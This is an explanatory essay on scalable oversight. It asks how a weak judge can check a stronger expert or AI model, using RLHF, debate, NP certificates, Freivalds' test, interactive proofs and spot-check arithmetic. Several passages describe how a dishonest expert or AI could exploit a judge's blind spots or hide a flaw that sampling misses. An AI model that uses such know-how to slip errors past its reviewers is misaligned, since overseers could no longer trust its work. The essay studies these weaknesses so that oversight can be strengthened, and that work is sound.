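# Judging expert arguments one could not have made: checking, producing and the oversight of AI

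## What does it mean to judge an argument one could not have made?

People regularly have to decide whether an expert is right about something they could not have worked out for themselves. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gave the example of two experts, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the minimum wage. Alice thinks that raising it is a cost-effective way to fight poverty, Bob thinks it isn't, and both care what Judy believes. If Judy had their background knowledge and could spend as long on the question as they have, she could hear all the arguments and make up her own mind. But she has to decide with much less time and without much of the background, and she often can't follow the considerations that matter to the dispute.

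Judy, the judge, is the person (or, in many experiments, the AI model) who must accept or reject a claim with limited time and knowledge. She does the checking, which means deciding whether an answer or argument she is given is correct. Alice and Bob do the producing, which covers both finding an answer and constructing an argument for it. Technical papers mostly call checking "verification" and producing "generation". Many real judges are worse off than Judy because they hear only one expert. A patient with one doctor, or a user with one chatbot, has no second expert like Bob to point out what the first left out.

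Christiano suggested having Alice and Bob bet on what Judy would conclude, so that she only needs to hear disputes worth her time. He wanted a way to delegate decisions to very intelligent AI systems, where the human overseer's time is scarcer than the arguers'.

### How AI puts people in Judy's place

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which of a model's answers are better and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Because the model learns from these verdicts, a judge's mistake affects more than the answer she misjudged. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *AI safety via debate* that this approach can fail when a task is too complicated for a human to judge directly. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the supervisor's task as answering a yes-or-no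 question without access to the right answer, such as whether a statement is true or whether someone came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions. He thought at the time that people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good, but he expected that to stop being true as models improved.

Checking an answer can take too much work even when a human could understand everything involved. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, imagine a developer who trains a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and to output, for each law, whether the company broke it. A human expert could check the output by reading the records carefully, but that work would produce only one training label.

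Work on this problem is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted somewhat, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) record in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, which fits a Judy who is short of time. By 2022 Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills, which fits a Judy who is short of knowledge. The term now covers both cases and means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do, or could not fully check, unaided.

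Once models are in use, the shortage of time seems to be the first problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but reviewers still have to cope with the quantity. The company expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and human review to become the bottleneck if it can't keep up. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that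 experts could not understand. They add that there is no documented case of a leading developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

The general public is also in Judy's position, mostly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, found that people already trust information from AI models on health and legal matters. Trust was lower for advice on personal relationships, though 38% of respondents still reported at least some.

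### Three claims behind one slogan

Hopes for Judy usually start from the idea that checking is easier than producing. Leike calls this the common theme of the various proposals for scalable oversight. The trouble is that people use the same words for three different claims:

- (a) For one and the same person, checking an answer takes less than producing it.
- (b) Checking is easy in absolute terms: the person can do it in the time she has, with what she knows.
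- (c) A weaker judge can check a stronger expert, including an expert who would like to slip something past her.

Claim (a) compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing one, but sets no limit on either. If Judy would need ten years to settle the minimum-wage question herself and two years to check Alice's answer, (a) is true, but it doesn't help her if she has only one free afternoon. Claim (b) doesn't imply (c) either. Judy might judge ordinary arguments quickly and accurately and still fail on arguments designed to exploit her particular blind spots.

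A desk chair shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The example draws on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), which explains why Wentworth expects less from delegation than Christiano does. Almost anyone can sit in a chair and tell whether it holds them and feels comfortable, though very few people could build one. But over the years Wentworth noticed that his neck got sore at his desk. His chair, desk and screen held his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusted to it without thinking, and the pain came so much later that he had to investigate to find the cause.

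Claim (a) still holds here. A buyer has to use a chair for months or study some ergonomics to learn whether it will hurt her neck, and she would have to do that and also learn carpentry to build one that she knows won't. Claim (b) fails because she can't find this out in five minutes in a showroom. Claim (c) fails because the manufacturer can work out what buyers notice in those five minutes. Even without malice, the company has little reason to spend money on removing a fault that buyers don't notice, since it doesn't affect sales. Wentworth thinks this is why most goods in his house are worse than they could be.

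One reply under Wentworth's post objected that he had attacked the wrong claim. The slogan is comparative, so hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the slogan only if making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. That is correct about (a), and it explains why people are right to buy chairs, since a buyer who can live with a mediocre chair gains a great deal from (a) alone. Hidden flaws in an AI system may be less tolerable. Another commenter accused Wentworth of treating all important properties as hard to check. He replied that one is enough, because people can't safely hand off the work of aligning a system if their survival depends on its having a property that is hard to check. Much of the disagreement about delegating work to AI seems to be about how many tasks resemble buying a chair and how many resemble aligning a dangerous system. Either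 way, anyone who relies on a judge to assess a more capable expert needs (c), and an argument for (a) doesn't establish it.

Even (a) has exceptions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, the producer can pick an easy one, while the checker has to judge whatever answer is given. For example, anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that are plainly different by giving one of them more lines. Deciding whether two large networks drawn by somebody else are the same network with the dots rearranged can be much harder. Judy can protect herself by sending back anything she can't follow and asking for a plainer case, but she will then reject some true claims.

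### What a verdict costs

That defence shows why it is not enough to ask whether Judy can check. We also need to know how long she takes, how often she accepts false claims, and how often she rejects true ones. A judge could avoid rejecting true claims by accepting everything, or avoid accepting false ones by rejecting everything, and neither would take any time. So either error rate means little without the other and the time she spent.

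The theory of proofs names two kinds of error control for a weak verifier who tests a powerful prover's claim. Guan and colleagues define a procedure as sound if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability, and complete if an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true one. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) apply these ideas to a human who reviews an AI model's argument and sometimes makes mistakes. They call a review $(\delta, \gamma)$-certified if a false claim has at most a $\delta$ chance of being accepted and a true claim defended by an honest model has at least a $1 - \gamma$ chance. They represent time as a limit on the number of rounds. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, or if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed.

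Adding checks catches more false claims, but it also rejects more true ones and leaves less time for each check. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a false claim passes each check half the time and a true claim passes 98% of the time, failing only when Judy slips or an honest expert answers clumsily. If she requires five passed checks, a false claim survives with probability $0.5^5$, about 3%, and a true one with probability $0.98^5$, about 90%. With twenty checks, the false claim's chance falls to roughly one in a million, but the true claim's falls to 67%. If Judy has one hour in total, she also has three minutes per check instead of twelve, so a true claim would probably pass each check less than 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues include this last effect in their model by dividing a fixed amount of effort among the rounds.

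Real judges can come to reject fewer right arguments but accept more wrong ones, without noticing the trade. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without AI advice. When a physician had started out wrong and the advice was right, the physician adopted it 34% of the time if none of its citations seemed to support it, and 77% of the time if at least one did. When the physician had started out right and the advice was wrong, adoption rose from 8% to 65%. The gap between adopting right and wrong advice therefore shrank from 26 percentage points without a supporting citation to 12 with one. Supporting citations went with more acceptance of both kinds of advice and less discrimination between them, but a study that measured only the uptake of right advice would have counted them a clear success. The physicians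 themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, so part of the pattern may come from people who were already inclined to agree.

Measuring both error rates requires an answer key, which Judy lacks. Researchers obtain one through sandwiching, a method Bowman and colleagues took from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. They choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts. In their example, people without medical training try to get only appropriate medical advice from a model, without help from clinicians or the medical literature. The experts score the result at the end. Leike notes that at some point there won't be any better-qualified humans to provide the key.

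### The argument and its author

Instead of checking arguments, Judy can decide whom to trust. If Alice has been right 95% of the time, Judy can always believe her and also be right 95% of the time on similar questions, while spending almost no time. That can easily be more accurate than examining the arguments herself. But Judy will accept every false claim Alice makes, including any Alice makes after discovering that Judy never checks. Alice's record also covers only questions whose answers somebody eventually found out, so it may be a poor guide to her accuracy on questions whose answers nobody can find out.

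People adjust their trust in AI systems only roughly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is the title of a 2026 paper whose participants answered scientific reasoning questions with an AI model arguing for one of the answers. When they could see afterwards who had been right, they did learn to trust a bad assistant less. Yet after four errors in a row it still persuaded them 61% of the time. Warnings don't fix this by themselves. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a pre-registered experiment with 500 people who looked for health information, descriptions of the risks lowered trust in AI models without making participants any more confident about when to rely on them. That is roughly what one should expect. A warning about the author applies equally to the author's true and false statements, and so gives the reader no help in telling them apart.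 (Outward signs of expertise, such as fluency or credentials, are a further route to trust.)

Judy judges an argument by its content when her verdict depends on something in it that she has tested. She can do this with an AI model's argument without looking inside the model. Zhang and colleagues stress that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but that a person can still check the explanation's content. In their example, an AI model reports to a conference organizer that it has made a schedule without conflicts. The organizer picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain hour, and checks it against fixed records. This check works equally well whether the model is honest, careless or hostile, but it can be very weak. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, a single random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict,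 and an organizer who wants to be nearly certain has to check nearly the whole list.

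## Why can checking an answer cost less than finding it?

Even checking all 200 requirements takes the conference organizer much less work than making the schedule, because she only has to look at one finished schedule. The person making the schedule has to search for one that meets the requirements. Moving one speaker to remove a conflict can create two more, and there are far too many possible schedules to try them all.

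The finished schedule is a certificate, extra information that lets a judge confirm an answer quickly. If the AI model had only replied that a schedule without conflicts exists, she would have had to trust it or search for one herself.

### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists often study certificates with satisfiability problems. Here is a small one, with four variables that can each be true or false ($\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", $\lnot$ means "not"):

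$$(a \lor b \lor c)\land(\lnot a \lor b \lor d)\land(\lnot b \lor c \lor \lnot d)\land(a \lor \lnot c \lor d)\land(\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c)$$

Each bracket is a clause, and a clause is true if at least one of its three parts is true. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes all five clauses true. Suppose Alice answers yes and gives Judy the assignment in which $a$ and $d$ are true and $b$ and $c$ are false. Judy finds that the first and fourth clauses are true because $a$ is true, the second because $d$ is true, and the third and fifth because $b$ is false. After these five quick checks, she knows that Alice is right.

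Alice's help is hardly worth having at this size, since there are only $2^4 = 16$ assignments and six of them work. But every extra variable doubles the number of assignments, while every extra clause adds only one check. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ assignments. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them, and Judy would still have only 400 clauses to check. (Good solving programs skip most assignments and would usually handle 100 variables quickly, so this is the cost of blind search and not of the best search.)

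Judy doesn't need to trust Alice. If no assignment works, every assignment Alice could write down makes some clause false, and Judy will find that clause. So this check is perfectly sound, and claim (c), that a weak judge can check a stronger and possibly dishonest expert, holds for Alice's "yes".

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a yes answer always has a certificate that a judge can check in polynomial time, and where every proposed certificate fails if the answer is no. Polynomial time means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a more familiar example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, which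 would take far too long. To check a proposed group, Judy only has to look up its 44,850 pairs.

The definition of NP is a somewhat loose guide to what Judy can do in an afternoon. A check that takes $n^{10}$ steps is also polynomial, but no person could carry it out for any but the shortest questions. Most questions people bring to experts also lack a precise rule for what counts as a valid certificate. For example, nobody can write down the rule Judy should apply to an argument about the minimum wage.

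### How much harder is finding?

The definition of NP does not require certificates to be hard to find. Whether finding them is hard is the subject of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without a certificate, and the problem is whether P and NP are the same class. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow informally describes P = NP as the idea that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most computer scientists believe that this is false, as Basu and Sabin report in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), but the problem was still open on December 3, 2026.

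Experts disagree about how long the P versus NP question will stay open. A proof that P ≠ NP has to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow's prediction is like being confident that people would fail for centuries. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that in late November he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

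The answer might make little practical difference to Judy. If P = NP, checking doesn't get any harder, but finding gets easier, and with a fast enough algorithm she could do without Alice. Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that one could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. But he allows that the algorithm might be too slow to ever use. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some satisfiability problems, though Fortnow allows that existing programs may still do fine on the problems people care about.

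Until October 2026 many researchers worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for satisfiability problems with three parts per clause, like the one above, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. The gap would then have been very wide, because finding a solution would have taken exponential time, while checking one takes time roughly proportional to the number of clauses.

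OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon after. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent now grows a little more slowly than $n$, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. But the saving in the exponent is tiny. If the constant hidden in the second $O$ is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000. For 1,000 variables it is about 1,050, which is worse than trying every assignment.

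In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider used OpenAI's own choice of parameters to work out that the version of the algorithm that reaches the bound above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could hold an input large enough for the algorithm to help. The result also doesn't carry over to all of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities), because translating that problem into satisfiability adds too many variables.

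So the refutation doesn't change the practical gap, but it weakens the theoretical case for one, since researchers had derived the hardness of many other problems from the hypothesis. Those problems may well be just as hard as they thought, but that argument for their hardness no longer holds. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That seems about right, since the refuted hypothesis was much stronger than P ≠ NP.

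He went back up to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in the 1970s. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a 20-by-20 table, both formulas are sums of about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand operations, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

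Anthropic proved that there is no fast way to compute the permanent, at least using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow (2026) explains in *VP ≠ VNP* that such a computation needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations for an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. This bound grows slowly but eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. With the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is about three million operations for $n = 1{,}000$, while the best known method takes around $2^{1000}$.

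The proof shows, without any unproved assumption, that a quantity with a short, simple definition can be very hard to compute using only addition and multiplication. But a computer can also inspect and manipulate the digits of its numbers, and Fortnow stresses that computations without this ability may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so P versus NP stays open. The result also doesn't address checking. As far as anyone knows, the value of a permanent has no short certificate, so Judy couldn't confirm Alice's number just by reading something Alice wrote down.

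### Testing a matrix product

Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) is a much more ordinary task, and its check is simple enough to go through in full. To compute each entry of the product $AB$, one multiplies the numbers in a row of $A$ by the matching numbers in a column of $B$ and adds the results. If the matrices have $n = 1{,}000$ rows and columns, each entry takes a thousand multiplications and nearly as many additions, so all million entries take about two billion operations.

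Suppose Alice gives Judy a table $C$ and says that it is $AB$. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that Judy can test this without multiplying the tables:

1. She picks a random column $r$ of 1,000 zeros and ones, by flipping a coin for each.
2. She computes $Br$, and then multiplies $A$ by the result to get $A(Br)$.
3. She computes $Cr$, and rejects $C$ if the two columns differ.

If $C = AB$, the two columns are always equal. Multiplying a table by a column requires a million multiplications and nearly a million additions. Judy does this three times, so one trial takes about six million operations.

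A small example shows how the test can catch or miss a mistake. Let $A$ have rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, and let $B$ have rows $(5, 6)$ and $(7, 8)$. The true product has rows $(19, 22)$ and $(43, 50)$, but Alice writes 51 instead of 50. If Judy's random column is $(0, 1)$, she gets $A(Br) = (22, 50)$ and $Cr = (22, 51)$, and rejects. If it is $(1, 0)$, both calculations give $(19, 43)$, and she misses the mistake. She catches it exactly when the second entry of her column is 1, which happens half the time.

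The same holds in general. If $C$ is wrong, the table of differences $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say in row $i$ and column $j$. $C$ can pass only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including the one in row $i$. Suppose Judy has flipped every coin except the one for $r_j$. The two possible values of $r_j$ give different results in row $i$, so at most one of them gives zero. A wrong table therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing a trial, however cleverly Alice chose her mistakes. Its chance of passing 20 independent trials is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

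Twenty trials take 120 million operations, 6% of the two billion needed to multiply directly. A correct product passes every trial. In the earlier made-up example of a fallible reviewer, twenty checks let through an equally small share of false claims but also rejected a third of the true ones. Judy avoids rejecting correct products because her check involves no judgment, though it does assume exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, she has to tolerate small differences. She also has to flip the coins after Alice hands over $C$, because if Alice knew $r$ beforehand, she could write down a wrong table that passes.

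With the six million operations of a single trial, Judy could instead recompute 3,000 randomly chosen entries of $C$. But if only one of the million entries were wrong, she would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, compared with 50% for the trial. The trial does better because a mistake in any entry of $C$ has an even chance of changing $Cr$. Neither an ordinary argument nor a conference schedule, at least in its usual form, has this kind of structure, which is why the organizer learns so little from a few random checks.

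Until recently, nobody could rule out that multiplying takes hardly more work than testing. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the number of steps needed to multiply grows hardly faster than $n^2$, the rate for the test. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it grows faster. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, reports in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that every computation using only the four basic operations needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For large enough tables, then, checking provably takes less work than finding in this setting.

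"Large enough" here means more than about 2.5 million rows, since only then does the proven minimum exceed the number of multiplications Judy needs. For $n = 1{,}000$, the minimum is about 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, while her 20 trials need 20 million multiplications even if multiplying by 0 or 1 counts as free. At ordinary sizes she saves effort because nobody has a practical method of multiplying the tables that uses few enough operations, though nobody has proved that such a method can't exist.

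### Why one flaw is easier to show than the absence of flaws

Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers. Alice can show that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another by naming them, but if she claims that no such group exists, she has nobody to name. Claims that a plan is the best one raise the same problem. A salesman's tour of 900 kilometers proves that a tour that short exists, but not that there is no shorter one. Nobody has found a kind of certificate that always exists and is short for such negative claims. Most complexity theorists expect that there is none, but proving this would also prove P ≠ NP.

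Arguments have the same asymmetry. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, and Bob says that step 617 doesn't follow from the steps before it. Judy can check that step and ignore the other 999, even if Bob took months to find it. If Bob is right, the step is a short certificate that Alice's argument fails, though her conclusion may still be true.

If Alice says that no step is bad, she can't point to anything that settles the question. How hard her claim is to check depends on the steps. In the best case, each step is small and explicit enough for Judy to check on its own, so she can read all 1,000. This takes more work than checking one step, but the amount is fixed in advance. Formal proofs, which a computer program checks step by step, work like this.

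In most arguments, some steps cover a huge number of cases, such as "this function returns the right result for every input". If the input is two 32-bit numbers, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ inputs. If the step is false, Bob can refute it with a single pair of numbers. Confirming it by trying every pair would take almost 600 years at a billion pairs per second. Sometimes a general reason covers all the cases. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without testing any pairs. But Alice has to find such a reason, and there may not be a short one.

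When she does find it, Judy benefits. For software, the general reason often consists of assertions, statements about the program's variables that hold whenever the program reaches a certain line. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* that finding such assertions is harder, in a precise sense, than checking ones that somebody has supplied.

Suppose an AI model points out a flaw in an argument, people fix it, and the model looks again, until it finds nothing more. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objected that this doesn't help, because the hard part is having a reason to trust the model when it reports that everything is fine. This seems slightly too pessimistic. The model's silence can be evidence, but only if Judy knows how often it finds flaws when they exist, and knows that it would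 report them. Say that 50 out of 100 arguments contain a flaw, and that a critic finds 80% of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm. It will have no complaint about 60 arguments, of which 10 are flawed, so the risk has dropped from one in two to one in six. If the critic finds only 20% of the flawed ones, 40 of the 90 remaining arguments are flawed, and Judy learns almost nothing from its silence.

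### Is checking ever harder than producing?

Wentworth wrote *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* to attack the inference from NP to everything else. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the lesson of P versus NP, he argued, is only that checking is easier than producing among problems for which checking is easy, which is much less impressive. His counterexample is a task about programs:

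- Producing: write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running.
- Checking: given some program, decide whether it halts.

Anyone who can program can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Suppose a program $H$ always answers this correctly. Then one could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own text and does the opposite of the answer. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ stops. Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ can't exist. Grinnell College's *Program Verification* (2007) points out that verifying that a program works includes verifying that it stops, so software verification can't be completely automated either.

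Several commenters thought the comparison was unfair because the producer can pick an easy case and the checker can't, as with the two networks of dots and lines. One compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, and deciding whether somebody else's pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is very hard, but a customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if Alice hands Judy a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one, Judy can tell her to try again without having to settle whether arithmetic is consistent.

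Another commenter objected that Wentworth's producer had supplied no evidence. In NP a judge checks an answer together with a certificate, but here she gets only the program. This objection seems strong, because someone who produced a thing on purpose often knows something that makes it easy to check. Alice can easily multiply two 300-digit primes, but if Judy gets only the result, she would have to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes, and no publicly known method could do that in practice. Alice knows the two primes and can give them to her. The objection has less force if Alice keeps her method to herself or doesn't know it. An AI model that has learned by trial and error to write good code may have no record of reasons to pass on.

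Judy also loses more by sending back whatever she can't confirm than the sand pile suggests. She could accept only programs without loops or recursion (functions that call themselves). Every such program halts, so she would never accept one that runs forever, but she would have to reject most useful software. She could reject less by also accepting loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance. But Turing's result implies that any rule that always reaches a verdict, and never accepts a program that runs forever, must reject some programs that do halt. Otherwise the rule would be the impossible $H$. So the reply works when the job Judy wants done has at least one solution simple enough for her to confirm. A great many programming jobs have such a solution, but nobody has shown that all of them do.

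Wentworth replied that asking for a clearer case helps with borderline cases, but somebody who wants to deceive Judy will look for a program that seems clear to her and isn't. For example, a program that starts at 0, keeps adding 0.1, and stops when it reaches exactly 1 seems certain to stop after ten additions, but it can run forever. Computers usually store 0.1 as a binary number that is very slightly off, so the total after ten additions is 0.9999999999999999 and never equals 1. Judy would not send this program back, because she wouldn't know there was anything to be unsure about.

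The commenter with the sand pile had expected tricks like this, and predicted that Judy would quickly see the mistake once somebody pointed it out. The prediction is correct here, since she only has to print the total after ten additions. Wentworth replied that the lack of known counterexamples is very weak evidence, because if people can't recognize some flaws even when they are pointed out, they would mostly fail to recognize examples of them too. He suggested looking for examples in a contest for deliberately confusing code. The commenter answered that he had looked at results from a similar contest, for programs that look innocent but do something harmful, and that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once shown where to look.

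He added that for software, Alice doesn't need Judy to follow her reasoning. If Alice says a system has a security hole, she can prove it by breaking in. Wentworth's worry is more serious where no such demonstration is possible. Bob can't run the economy twice to show Judy which step in Alice's case for a higher minimum wage was wrong, so Judy has to understand his objection well enough to judge it.

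## Can one untrusted expert be checked by questioning?

If Judy has no Bob to find the bad step, she can still question Alice. Judy can learn more by asking questions Alice couldn't prepare for than by reading anything Alice writes down. This works even for some claims with no known short certificate.

Take the two networks of dots and lines again. If they are the same network with the dots rearranged, Alice can prove it by listing which dot corresponds to which. If they are different, nobody knows a kind of short list that would always prove it. But in the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for Judy to test this claim too:

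1. Alice claims that the two networks are different.
2. Judy secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, rearranges its dots at random, and shows Alice the result.
3. Alice says which network Judy chose.
4. Judy rejects the claim if Alice is wrong. Otherwise she asks again with fresh coin flips, and accepts after 20 right answers.

If the networks are different, Alice can always answer correctly, given enough computing power. If they are the same, the picture is equally likely to have come from either, so even a superhumanly intelligent Alice can only guess. Her chance of guessing right 20 times is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Judy never has to compare the networks herself, but she must hide her coin flips.

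Exchanges like this are interactive proofs, which must be complete and sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines an exchange as complete if Judy accepts a true claim from an honest Alice with probability 1, and as sound if Judy accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, whatever strategy Alice uses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. In the example, $\delta = 2^{-20}$. An interactive proof with a small $\delta$ therefore establishes claim (c), that a weak judge can check a stronger and possibly dishonest expert, for the questions it covers. If soundness holds only against an Alice with limited computing time, computer scientists call the exchange an interactive argument.

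Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE (1992) shows that there is an interactive proof for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computer would need exponential time. The theorem also covers negative claims, such as the claim that no group of 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other.

The proof turns the claim into statements about polynomials, which are expressions like $x^3 + 2x$. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so a mistake in one shows up almost everywhere, unlike a conflict in a conference schedule. If Alice gives a wrong polynomial and Judy tests it at a random point out of a million, Judy's chance of missing the lie is at most three in a million.

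Alice may need an astronomical amount of time to answer Judy's questions, so researchers look for "doubly efficient" proofs, in which an honest Alice needs only polynomial time and Judy needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found such proofs for computations whose steps can mostly run in parallel.

### How many spot checks are enough?

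Outside mathematics, questioning an expert often comes down to spot checks. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the items behind a claim is wrong, the chance that $q$ random checks all miss the wrong ones is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^q.$$

Suppose a false claim has one flaw hidden among 20 items. If Judy picks items at random and may repeat them, she needs 59 checks to push her chance of missing the flaw below 5%, since $0.95^{58}$ is about 5.1% and $0.95^{59}$ about 4.8%. Going through the whole list would take only 20. Random sampling without repeats would also take all 20, because checking 19 different items still leaves exactly a 5% chance of missing the flaw.

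Now suppose the claim can be false only if at least 10% of a million items are wrong. Then 29 random checks are enough, since the chance that they miss every error is at most $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. The same number would be enough for a billion items, because the formula doesn't depend on the length of the list.

So before Judy samples anything, she should ask how much would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. Suppose Alice sorts a million customer complaints, labels 60% as being about late deliveries, and concludes that most are. If at most half actually are, at least 10% of her labels are wrong, and checking 29 at random will probably turn up an error. If Alice instead claims that every label is right, a single wrong label makes her claim false, and Judy would have to check nearly all of them.

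Chen and colleagues call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers it relies on change. A wrong output then requires more than that fraction of wrong answers. They think this is a natural assumption when the answers are human judgments, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

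This seems too optimistic for claims that everything is in order. Their own motivating example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose it has 200 passages and five lawyers judge each one, giving 1,000 answers. Alice can hide a bad passage by changing three of the five answers about it, only 0.3% of the total. Judy would have to recheck more than 600 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the three, while a single lawyer could check the whole contract with 200 judgments. Having five lawyers judge each passage guards against their own mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking this kind of claim.

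### Claims that rest on human judgment

A program that reviews the contract could ask a lawyer about each passage in turn. The program's steps are explicit, but nobody can write down the steps by which the lawyer reaches a verdict. Theorists therefore model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but not look inside. A web search or an experiment can also serve as an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the examples of a laboratory test on a drug candidate and a physician's opinion on whether an employee is fit to work at heights.

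Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over to such computations. Its proof translates every step into polynomials, and the lawyer's answers come without steps to translate. A result that still holds when everyone involved can query an arbitrary oracle is said to relativize, and Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute have argued that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is one reason for the interest in debate, which does relativize but assumes that one of two experts is honest.

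Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no fast method for checking a single expert works for every oracle. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but a repeated question always gets the same answer. Their result holds even if Judy can question Alice at length, and even if Alice has limited computing time.

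Suppose a program puts a million yes-or-no questions to the oracle and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Alice can reverse the report by lying about one answer. Since the answers follow no pattern, Judy can test one only by asking the oracle the same question. If she asks 1,000 of the million, she has a 0.1% chance of finding the lie.

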